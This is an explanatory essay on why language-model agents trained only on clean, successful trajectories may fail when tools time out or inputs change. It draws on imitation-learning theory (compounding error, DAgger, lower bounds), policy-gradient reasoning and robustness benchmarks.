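# Why agents trained only on clean trajectories may fail under perturbation

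## What the claim says and what "clean" can mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers commonly train these agents on records of successful runs. Researchers disagree about whether this practice explains why agents break down when something goes wrong in use, and the dispute is hard to follow because "clean" and "reward landscape" each have several meanings in this literature.

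Suppose an agent books flights. In every run in its training data, the booking tool returned a confirmation number, and the agent passed it on to the customer. In use, the tool returns "Tool execution timed out". The agent could try again, check whether the booking went through, use another tool, or tell the customer that there is no booking yet. It could also make up a confirmation number. None of the runs in its training data included a timeout, so they didn't favour any of these actions over the others. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. Its software intercepts a model's first tool call, returns the timeout message in place of the result, and scores the model's next turn. A retry with the correct tool earns full credit, while giving up or repeating a wrong call earns nothing. The fault is realistic. LangChain, a framework for building agents, sets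 no time limit on requests by default, so an agent can wait forever on a slow tool.

The claim is that an agent trained only on clean runs gets no training signal about what to do after a mistake, a tool failure or a change in its environment, and therefore tends to fail in those situations. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) applies this claim to current practice as a whole, arguing that training pipelines optimise only for success and so never expose models to the tool failures that dominate real use. It later softens this by acknowledging that noisy inputs occasionally enter training.

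A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action given what it has seen so far. Here the policy is a neural network, and π(a | h) is the probability that it picks action a after the history h. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given state, and the return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The booking agent might receive a single reward at the end, 1 if the airline's database holds the right booking and 0 otherwise.

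The state distribution is how often a given policy visits each state in a given environment. It depends on the policy, because a careless policy reaches the state "wrong date entered" more often than a careful one, and on the environment, because no policy reaches the state "booking timed out" if the tool never times out. The success path is the set of states that clean trajectories pass through, and states that they never or almost never reach are off the path. Coverage is how well the training data include the states that the agent will meet in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

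Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recorded expert actions: for each recorded state, training raises the probability of the action that the expert took. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example outputs, and when the examples are agent trajectories it is behaviour cloning. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the quantity that SFT minimises as

L = −E₍ₕ,ₐ₎∼D_clean [ log π(a | h) ],

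the average, over pairs of history and action in the dataset D_clean, of how surprising the policy finds the recorded action. They locate the trouble in D_clean, since all its histories come from successful executions. The formula puts no direct constraint on π(a | h) when h ends in a timeout. A slip by the agent itself can also carry it to such unfamiliar histories, where further slips are likelier (compounding error).

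In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent produces its own runs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but the agent must reach a state before it can learn from the reward there.

### What counts as a clean run

A clean run is often just a successful one. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes rejection sampling fine-tuning as a standard way to train language-model agents. In this method, a model attempts each task several times, and the developer discards the failed attempts and uses the rest for SFT. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, and the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test became the training set.

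Success is a poor guide to the quality of individual steps, though. In the successful computer-use runs behind *WebSTAR* (2025), fewer than half of the steps were correct. Conversely, a manual check of 20 trajectories for *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* found that no more than 24% of the steps in unresolved runs were mistaken. Success-filtered data can thus contain many mistakes and repairs, but it lacks runs in which the repair failed or the right ending was to stop. If the airline's system is down all day, an agent that honestly reports "I could not book this" fails a check for a booking, and the filter discards the run.

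In a stricter usage, a clean run contains no mistakes, even ones the agent corrected. *WebSTAR* moves in this direction by training only on the correct steps of successful runs, which halved the dataset and improved results on every task tested. A developer can either delete a wrong step from the run or keep it in the history without training the agent to imitate it. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) takes the second approach to repeated, stalled steps in training an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The agent still learns to imitate the later step that breaks out of the stall. If the booking agent types the wrong date, notices and corrects it, deleting the mistake leaves a run with the right date from the start. This removes an example of recovery, the return from an off-path state to a course that completes the task, from the data. If the mistake stays in the history, the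 agent can still learn the correction.

RL has its own version of this choice. Many RL methods score a run against other runs of the same task. A successful run that made errors and recovered can score below the others, and training then discourages the steps that led to its recovery. If the run scores above the others, training reinforces its errors too. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) turns off both kinds of update. *CLEANER* (2026) instead treats the failures that standard training leaves in the agent's history as noise, and trains on "purified" trajectories.

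The remaining sense of "clean" describes the environment, regardless of what the agent does in it. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic training environments in which simulated users are always clear and helpful and tools always behave stably. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in both training and evaluation. Such an environment can still return errors. The tools in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) return realistic error messages for invalid inputs and missing resources, but the agent's own call usually causes these errors. The tool simulator of *ParaAgent* (2026) also injects rate limits and network failures that the agent did not cause, so the criticism of "existing pipelines" in general is too broad.

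Training data can be clean in some of the three senses but not others. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), an agent for weather reporting, admits a run to its fine-tuning set only if the verifier gives the answer full credit and no infrastructure failure occurred. A run in which the model repaired an error in its own code remains eligible. The data therefore contain no failed runs or environmental faults, but they may still contain mistakes, although runs with fewer execution errors get priority when there is a choice between eligible runs.

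The claim therefore means something different for each usage of "clean". An agent trained on success-filtered data has often seen mistakes, so it is more defensible to say that it has seen only mistakes that turned out to be reparable. SFT on mistake-free runs shows the agent no mistakes, and therefore no recoveries of any kind. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), training on successful runs raised a recovery score from 19.9% to 23.6%, while training on the same amount of text from runs that contained recoveries raised it to 35.2%.

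RL in a well-behaved environment is different because the agent explores, makes mistakes and receives low reward for them, so its training includes its own failures. Lv and colleagues, for instance, gave their RL agent a basic error code whenever a call failed. Trained this way, the booking agent would learn what happens when it sends a malformed date, but not what happens when a call times out, because the environment never produces a timeout, however much the agent explores. Whether lessons from the agent's own mistakes carry over to failures in the environment is an empirical question.

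### Which reward landscape

People who hold the claim sometimes say that clean training leaves the reward landscape unexplored off the success path. "Reward landscape" has at least three technical meanings, and the claim fits some better than others.

On the most literal reading, the landscape is the reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to every state s and action a. Santana illustrates rewards with a rabbit on a grid of four cells. The rabbit moves from cell A to B for a reward of 0, then to D, where a carrot earns it +10, and then into the hazardous cell C for −100. If a clean record stops at the carrot, it omits the −100, but the reward function still assigns −100 to that last move. The true reward function is defined off the clean path too, but clean training has no samples of it there.

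Even this wording is loose for SFT, because the loss contains no reward. It compares the policy's action with the recorded one. The same comparison would apply off the path, but the data doesn't record what the expert would have done there.

A second reading takes the landscape to be the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters θ,

J(θ) = E_τ∼π_θ [ Σₜ rₜ ],

where τ is a trajectory that the policy π_θ produces. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plots such surfaces for agents in video games and simulated control tasks: it takes the network at some stage of training, shifts its parameters a little in two random directions and measures the average return at each point. "Off the path" has no direct meaning on this surface, since a single point on it stands for a whole policy together with all the states that the policy visits. The surface does depend on the environment, however. If the booking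 tool never fails in training, a policy that would retry after a timeout and one that would invent a confirmation number, otherwise identical, have the same J(θ). The policy gradient, the slope that many RL methods climb, has nothing to tell them apart by.

The landscape can also be a learned estimate. A reward model is a learned function that estimates reward when the true reward can't be computed, and a value function estimates the expected return from a state onwards. *SLOPE* (2026) plots "reward landscapes" in this sense, showing what several reward models predict over the same set of states. The plots include only states whose true reward is zero, so any hills come from the models' estimates. In this reading, the region off the path has values because a neural network returns a number for any input, but the network may have had no training data there. An agent that relies on those values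 could receive a wrong signal, whereas the other two readings suggest the signal would be missing.

These readings can differ in practice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical study of RL with reward models that stand in for human judgement, distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from the shape of the objective that training maximizes. Even an accurate reward model produces a flat objective if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the policy currently does.

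### Where a perturbation enters

A perturbation is a change at test time that training did not contain. The usual measure of its effect is the robustness gap, the success rate without the perturbation minus the success rate with it. Chen and colleagues also compute this gap during training, and make the disturbances harder once it falls below 0.05.

Perturbations differ in the point at which they enter the loop between agent and environment.

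| Point of entry | In the booking case | Examples from the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The customer misspells the destination | Typos and paraphrases (Zhou and colleagues); irrelevant detail around the request (Lv and colleagues) |
| Which actions are available | The booking tool has a new name, or a second tool shares its name | Same-name decoys (Zhou and colleagues); random identifiers in place of tool names (Lv and colleagues) |
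| How the environment responds | The tool times out | Timeouts, rate limits, malformed output (Zhou and colleagues); truncated or misleading results (Chen and colleagues) |
| The task itself | The customer wants a hospital appointment, or a flight that does not exist | A move from address queries to medical registration; requests with a necessary condition missing (Lv and colleagues) |

Some of the sources classify perturbations differently. Wang and colleagues distinguish only between noise from users and noise from tools. Zhou and colleagues have a separate "reward" category for misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed, but the agent reads those descriptions as text, so they count here as changes to what it observes.

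Where a perturbation enters matters for the claim because an agent can cause some of these situations itself but not others. An invalid call may produce an error message much like a broken tool's, so an RL agent may have seen something similar in training, but its actions will never rename its tools. The effect can also spread beyond where it started. Lv and colleagues point out that an altered observation enters the history and conditions every later decision.

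### Three views of the failures

According to the claim, missing coverage causes the failures, and training on off-path states would prevent many of them. The opposing view is that clean training can be enough, because a good enough policy either seldom leaves the path or copes with states it never trained on. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition for simulated household robots, reports a result consistent with this second view. Its demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. Adding recovery data helped on single tasks at small scale, but the base policy closed most of the gap on its own as the main training run progressed.

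Another view is that coverage may matter but doesn't account for the agent's goal. Suppose the cheapest flight was always listed first in training. An agent that picks the cheapest flight and one that picks the first flight would earn the same reward on every run, and adding simulated timeouts would not distinguish them. Both might learn to recover from a timeout and still book different flights once the order of the list changes.

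## How small errors grow in imitation learning

The best theoretical support for the claim comes from research on imitation learning, which trains policies on an expert's demonstrations. Behaviour cloning is its simplest form. Standard supervised learning theory assumes that a model will be used on examples from the same distribution as its training examples. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that an agent's actions break this assumption because they influence which states it sees next. They showed that errors can compound as a result, and that the guarantee for behaviour cloning weakens with the square of the task's length.

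### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For the booking agent, a step could cost 0 if it helps towards the right booking and 1 if it doesn't. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under the policy π, so that lower is better here, and let π* be the expert's policy. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner, placed in a state that the expert visits, picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

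J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

To see why, suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state, and the environment responds identically whenever they act identically. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, the two runs are the same, so the learner is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the runs first diverge at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. The chance that they have diverged by step t is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ, which can't exceed Tε because ε is the average of all T error rates.

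Once the learner has left the expert's path, it may reach states that the expert never visits, and ε does not measure its behavior there. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the learner has a cost of 1 at every remaining step and the expert would have had a cost of 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most Tε, and over T steps it adds up to at most T × Tε = T²ε. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, which is about half as much but still grows with the square of T. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

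The derivation assumes that the expert always picks the same action in the same state and the environment is the same in training and in use. It also takes ε to be the true error rate on the expert's states, which can be higher than the error rate on the training set. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour after a mistake. A learner that acts sensibly in unfamiliar states can do far better than T²ε.

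Some problems are this bad, however. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training the model receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 items, the formula they quote gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors were independent.

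### A task of 100 steps

If an agent with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 never gets back on the path after its first mistake, the probability that it is off the path after step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over the 100 steps gives an expected 37 steps off the path. The bound T²ε is 100, the whole run. The expected number is lower because the first mistake often comes late, and about 37% of runs contain no mistake.

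If the agent has a 0.5 chance of recovering at each off-path step, it still makes about one mistake per run, but each mistake keeps it off the path for two steps on average. It therefore spends about 2 steps off the path instead of 37. Even a recovery chance of 0.1 would bring the figure down to about 8.

| Steps (T) | Error rate (ε) | Expected off-path steps, no recovery | Expected off-path steps, recovery chance 0.5 |
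|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 37.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 114.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 18.8 | 0.4 |

The quadratic growth is easiest to see at the lower error rate. Doubling the task length there nearly quadruples the number of off-path steps for the agent that can't recover, but only doubles it for the agent that can.

The two agents have the same ε, so both match the expert 99% of the time on held-out expert runs. This test doesn't reveal that one of them will spend a third of its time in use off course. The agents differ only in how they act after a mistake, and mistake-free runs contain no examples of that. The column without recovery is an extreme case, though, since success-filtered data usually contain some recoveries.

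### Supplying the missing states

If some states are missing from the data, a developer can try to add them, along with the right action in each. The problem of missing states is old in automated driving. Lecture slides from the University of Washington begin their history of it with ALVINN, a three-layer neural network that steered the Navlab test vehicles using 30-by-32-pixel images. ALVINN learned from about five minutes of driving per type of road, and good driving of that length will include few views from the edge of the lane.

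For a self-driving system, a developer can create off-center views by shifting a recorded image sideways, as if the vehicle had drifted, and using the road's geometry to calculate the steering that would bring it back. Nobody has to drive off course to collect the data. But the developer has to anticipate each kind of displacement, and geometry can't determine what a booking agent should do about a timeout.

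With DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the developer doesn't have to guess which states are missing, because the learner finds them by making mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
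4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's answers in step 3 serve only as training labels, since the learner has already acted. If it drove the car towards the ditch, the data now include the view of the ditch and the steering the expert would have chosen there. In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions in step 2, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

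Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. With behaviour cloning, more expert laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap. The laps were all very similar and did not show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds its policy no longer fell off. Both methods trained the same kind of linear controller on the same image features, so the continued falls under behaviour cloning were due to the demonstrations rather than a limit of the controller.

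Their second game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data didn't cover being pressed against one. The cloned policy often ended up in that position and stayed there, and more expert data again made no difference. DAgger's policies also reached such positions during training, but the expert showed them which actions to take there, and they learned to get free. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

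A test on handwriting recognition produced a much smaller effect. The model read words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that the previous guess was only a small part of the model's input. Misreading one letter also doesn't change the image of the next. A language-model agent is more like the kart, since its earlier calls and their results make up much of its input at each step.

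These experiments date from 2011 and used linear models with no prior knowledge of the world, so they aren't conclusive evidence of how a large pretrained network behaves once it leaves the demonstrated trajectory. They do show that adding the learner's own states to the training data can help even when adding more clean runs doesn't. Developers have since adapted DAgger to language-model agents.

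### Why DAgger's bound is linear

DAgger measures ε, the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert, on the states that the learner itself reaches, whereas behaviour cloning measures it on the expert's states.

Ross and colleagues then compare a series of hybrid runs. In each one the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. Raising t by one changes a single decision, which the learner now makes in a state that it reached by itself. If it agrees with the expert, the expected cost stays the same. If it disagrees, the expected cost rises by at most some amount u, given that the expert takes over straight afterwards. The learner disagrees with probability ε on average, and there are T such changes, so

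J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The quantity u is the most damage a single wrong action can do when a competent agent takes over afterward. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays constant as tasks get longer if the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of states it normally visits. In the 100-step example, a mistake that takes two steps to repair gives u = 2, and the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. If nobody can repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

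In the booking case, u is small for a wrong date in an unsubmitted form, because one correction fixes it, and large for a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. Because u is a property of the task and the expert, a small u does not mean that the learner knows how to recover. The learner also needs a low error rate in the states that follow its mistakes, and DAgger collects extra data to lower that rate.

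Each new policy visits somewhat different states from the policy that collected the latest data, so it isn't obvious that the procedure reaches a low error rate. Training on all the data so far addresses this problem. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a game in which the learner commits to a policy and then sees its loss on the states that policy visits. Under certain conditions, the average loss over the rounds approaches ε_N, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight over all N rounds. At least one policy does no worse than the average, and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, its cost is at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant.

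The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of the neural networks used in modern agents generally doesn't have this shape as a function of their parameters. The expert must also be available throughout training and know what to do in the odd situations the learner gets into. In addition, ε_N may be larger than the ε of behaviour cloning, because a single policy has to match the expert in a wider range of states. If the model is too simple to do that, part of the advantage over behaviour cloning is lost.

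### Mistakes that nobody can repair

A bound on the loss of behaviour cloning does not settle whether another algorithm could do better with the same data, a question Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They found a weakness in the example that Ross and Bagnell had used to show quadratic growth. That example has a policy with error rate ε and quadratic loss, but behaviour cloning would not produce it, because a single demonstration is enough for cloning to match the expert perfectly.

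Their own analysis covers tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which data about one state don't help the learner in any other. The learner receives N expert runs and copies the expert in the states they cover. On average, the probability that the expert's next state is missing from the data is at most on the order of |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in the quadratic bound gives a shortfall in reward of at most about |S|T²/N. Keeping that guarantee the same for a task twice as long takes four times as many demonstrations.

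Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every environment. They construct an environment with a dead end, where the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. In every other state, the expert's action leads to a new randomly drawn state, and any other action leads to the dead end. Most states are rare, each drawn with probability 1/(N + 1), so there is about a 37% chance that none of the N demonstrations visits a given rare state at a given step. A learner that reaches a state the demonstrations missed at that step has to guess the expert's action, and a wrong guess leads to the dead end.

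The lower bound still holds if the learner can ask the expert for advice. Suppose the learner gets N runs of its own and can ask for the right action in every state it visits. If it departs from the expert's advice, it falls into the dead end and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore learns most by following the advice at every step, which gives it the same data as N demonstrations. This means that DAgger is no better than behaviour cloning in the worst case.

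This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because u is about as large as T in this environment. The expert can't leave the dead end either, so a mistake at the first step loses the entire reward even if the expert takes over immediately. The bound uTε is then no better than T²ε.

A year later, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues called this construction pathological in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, noting that drivers, for example, often recover from a local mistake. They repeated the analysis for tasks in which one wrong action, followed by expert play, lowers expected reward by at most μ, which plays the same role as u. A learner that can query the expert has a shortfall of about μ|S|T/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner with only the expert's recorded runs can still have a shortfall of order |S|T²/N, even when μ = 1. For a task of 100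 steps with μ = 1, the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

This result is the strongest support for the claim in this line of work. The mistakes are easy to repair and the expert knows how to repair them, yet no algorithm can reliably learn this from runs in which the expert never made them. However, the result concerns the worst environment for each learner, and many practical tasks may be easier.

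Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, argue that mistakes are often not easy to repair in risk-sensitive environments, where a single bad action can do serious harm. They also object to having the expert label a run without controlling it, because this is unsafe and people give worse answers when they can't feel the effect of their actions. In their method, the expert takes over when the learner's intended action would be much worse than the expert's, and leaves small errors alone. Their analysis doesn't require every mistake to be repairable, but to avoid compounding error it assumes that the learner rarely makes very harmful errors.

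Recoverability can also guide which off-path states to collect. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) presents RECON, a method that explores states where its model of the environment is uncertain, but favours those from which it predicts the policy can return to the expert's course. This keeps exploration close to the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the recoverability condition and used uncertainty alone, early learning held up but later performance fell, most clearly on a simulated walking robot and a maze task. Useful off-path training data may therefore lie in a fairly narrow band around the expert's path.

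### How far the theory reaches

The lower bounds depend on the learner having no way to work out the right action in a state it hasn't seen. Rajaraman and colleagues found in 2020 that the growth falls from T² to T^1.5 if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, because it can then work out how to correct some of its mistakes without having seen the expert do so. A 2021 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues showed that if the expert's choices follow one linear rule at every step, a learner that exploits this can achieve a shortfall that grows in proportion to T using only recorded runs. Other researchers have since shown that behaviour cloning can avoid dependence on the horizon altogether under suitable conditions.

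Unlike a learner that treats every state as unrelated to the rest, a language model has been trained on text about timeouts and wrong dates before it is trained on bookings, so it may respond sensibly to a situation that its agent training never included. In the 100-step example, its chance of recovery may therefore start well above zero. The theory shows how much the outcome depends on that chance but gives no way to predict it for a particular model.

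The theorems also deal with mistakes the agent makes in an unchanged environment, whereas many perturbations in agent benchmarks are faults in the environment itself. The same arithmetic extends to these faults. If the tools in the 100-step task also fail at 1% of steps, independently of the agent's errors, and each failure takes the agent off the path permanently, the expected number of off-path steps rises from 37 to about 57, even though the agent's error rate on clean data is still 1%.

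DAgger collects only states that the learner reaches in the training environment, so, like RL, it can't provide training on timeouts if the booking tool never times out there.

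## Why reinforcement learning teaches little about states it never visits

For a policy stored as a table, RL provably changes nothing in states the agent never reaches. Training a neural network policy does change its behaviour in those states, but the new behaviour is never tested against the reward.

### The policy gradient in a table

Suppose the agent keeps a separate number θ(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and turns the numbers for a state into probabilities with the softmax function:

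π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b).

Raising one number makes that action likelier in that state and the other actions there less likely. Let J(θ) be the expected return, so that higher is better. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of J for each number in the table:

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a).

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to s in one run of the current policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s, minus the expected return from s when the policy picks the action. Training changes each number in proportion to its slope.

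The factor d(s) appears because RL methods estimate the slope by summing contributions from each step of the agent's runs, and a step in one state affects only the numbers stored for that state. If the agent never visits s, d(s) is zero, which makes the whole product zero however large the rewards at stake in s. More training doesn't help unless the agent starts to visit s.

After a timeout, the booking agent might have four equally likely actions, one leading to a successful booking (return 1) and the other three to failure (return 0). The good action's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and its slope is d(s) × 0.25 × 0.75. That slope is about 0.019 if one run in ten contains a timeout, about 0.00019 if one in a thousand does, and zero if none do.

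The slope also depends on the middle factor, π(a | s). If the agent picks the good action only 1% of the time, the slope is about 19 times smaller than for the undecided agent, even with the same number of timeouts. An agent that starts with a firm habit of inventing confirmation numbers would therefore be slow to lose it.

Some of the experiments below instead use Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Tabular Q-learning has the same limitation, because it updates an estimate only when the agent tries that action in that state.

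### What a neural network changes

A language-model agent can't use such a table, because almost every history it meets is new. Its network computes all action probabilities from shared parameters, so an update prompted by one state also changes what the agent does in others. For a small training step of size η, the change in an unvisited state u is roughly

Δ log π(a | u) ≈ η × ∇log π(a | u) · ∇J.

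The dot product compares the direction in which training moves the parameters with the direction that would make action a more likely in the unvisited state u. The training direction comes entirely from visited states, so training changes the probability of a in u only as a side effect, raising it if the dot product is positive and lowering it if the dot product is negative.

Training on clean runs could improve or worsen the booking agent's response to a timeout. It might teach the agent to read the tool's result before answering, which would help. It might also teach the agent that the message after a booking call always contains a confirmation number, which would make it more likely to invent one after a timeout. Clean runs reward both habits equally. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but they usually compute it on the agent's own runs, so it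 doesn't constrain the response to a timeout either.

The mathematics supports a weaker claim for neural networks than for tables. Training on clean trajectories can improve a network's behaviour in states it never visited, but whether it does depends on how the network generalises from the states it did visit.

### Ten steps with an unreliable tool

A small example shows how much harm an untrained response can do. A task has ten steps, each with one tool call. In training the tool never fails, and the agent learns to complete every step. In use, the tool fails with probability 0.1 at each step. After a failure, the agent has four possible actions. One lets it recover and continue, and the other three ruin the run.

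With a table-based policy, the agent has had no update for the failure state. If it started with equal probabilities there, it still has them, and it recovers with probability 0.25. It gets through a step if the tool works, or if the tool fails and the agent recovers, so its chance of completing the task is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25)¹⁰ = 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

The agent that hasn't learned to recover has a robustness gap of 54 percentage points, while one that had would succeed every time under perturbation. Both score 100% in the training environment, so a test there can't tell them apart.

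| Chance of recovery after a failure | Chance of getting through a step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 100% |

The starting chance of 0.25 is an assumption, and a pretrained model could begin much higher or lower. A model that retries after nine out of ten failures already reaches 90% without any training on failures.

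The example also suggests that training might not need many failures. If the tool failed at one step in a thousand during training, about 1% of runs would contain a failure, or about 100 runs in 10,000. An undecided agent would recover in about 25 of those by chance. Learning from so few examples would be slow, but the slope would no longer be zero.

### Why a mastered environment stops teaching

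Many developers train language-model agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Chen and colleagues give the score of run i as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This score serves as the advantage of every action in the run. If six of eight runs succeed with reward 1 and two fail with reward 0, each success scores about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes the actions of the successful runs likelier and those of the failed runs less likely.

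If all eight runs succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The same is true if all eight fail. (In practice, programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

Groups without a failure become common as the agent improves. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight runs contain no failure, and at 99.9%, more than 99% of them do. Larger groups delay this. Chen and colleagues used 64 runs per task. At that size, 53% of groups would contain no failure at a success rate of 99%, and 94% at 99.9%.

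GRPO still learns strongly from the remaining groups that mix successes and failures. A single failure among 64 runs gets an advantage of about −7.9, so training pushes hard against the last mistakes in the clean environment. Once the agent has mastered every task, these rewards no longer change its behavior, and its response to a timeout stays wherever earlier updates happened to leave it. Rewards with partial credit can still differ between successful runs, and training then follows those differences.

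Disturbing some of the runs restores the signal, but in a group that mixes clean and disturbed runs, the clean ones would tend to score above average merely because their tools worked. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each run only with others of the same type, clean or disturbed. The agent can then still learn something about disturbances from a task that it always completes under clean conditions.

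### How visits narrow as the policy improves

The visit count d(s) depends on the current policy, so it changes during training. Early on, the booking agent may enter a wrong date in 20% of runs, which gives it many chances to learn the correction. If it later makes this mistake in only 0.1% of runs, it visits the state "wrong date entered" 1/200 as often. Making fewer mistakes is desirable, but it also gives the agent less practice at repairing them.

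A table would preserve what the agent had learned about wrong dates, but in a network, updates from other states can overwrite it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model may lose its knowledge of states it doesn't see often enough, even if it explored them earlier. Their training method counters this by running several copies of the agent at once, some exploring more than others, so that the data stay varied after the agent has learned to do well.

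In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) compared the states visited by six agents that had learned to make a simulated humanoid robot run, two from each of three RL algorithms. Plotted in two dimensions, the six sets of states barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Videos showed that each agent held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. One of the algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), rewards agents for varying their actions, but its agents also settled into a small set of routes.

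A two-dimensional plot can make groups of points look more separate than they are. Better evidence comes from placing agents in states off their usual route and measuring what they do.

### Starting agents off their usual route

Witty, Lee and colleagues ran an early set of such tests in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained agents on a copy of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player avoids five enemies and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment of a grid. The agents used deep Q-networks, a neural-network form of Q-learning.

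The game always begins in the same position, so the researchers could separate two kinds of unfamiliar state. Off-policy states are ones the agent could reach but doesn't under its own policy. The researchers produced these by letting a person or a differently trained agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. Unreachable states can't arise in the training game. To create these, the researchers changed the board before play began, for example by removing enemies, marking up to four segments as already crossed, or starting the player somewhere else.

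Some small changes had large effects. In one example, marking a single segment as crossed cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, although this left the agent at least as close to completing the level. After changes to the segments or the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost the game without crossing a single segment. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained with some segments already crossed earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained on random starting positions earned 90%.

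The agent also overestimated its future reward in both kinds of unfamiliar state, whereas in the ordinary game its estimates were only slightly off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Because the agent used these estimates to choose its actions, the overestimates did more harm than having no estimates would have.

Witty and colleagues then varied the training. Agents trained until their reward stopped rising did slightly worse in the changed games than agents whose training stopped earlier, which fits the idea that updates also change behaviour in states the agent never visits, where nothing corrects it. Shrinking the network sometimes helped a little. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward both from human starting positions and in the games with a changed board.

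That last result supports the claim, since more varied training states helped, but it also shows a limit. Random actions can't remove an enemy or add a segment, so the agent improved in states that its training still didn't include. Training may not need to cover every perturbation if practice in other unfamiliar states carries over.

Lan and colleagues ran their tests five years later and left the environment unchanged. One agent controlled a simulated robot for a while, then another took over and had to keep it from falling. The researchers called the first agent a "stranger" because the two had trained separately. The handover states came from the strangers' best runs, so a competent policy could clearly continue from them. The study covered 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robot types and four algorithms.

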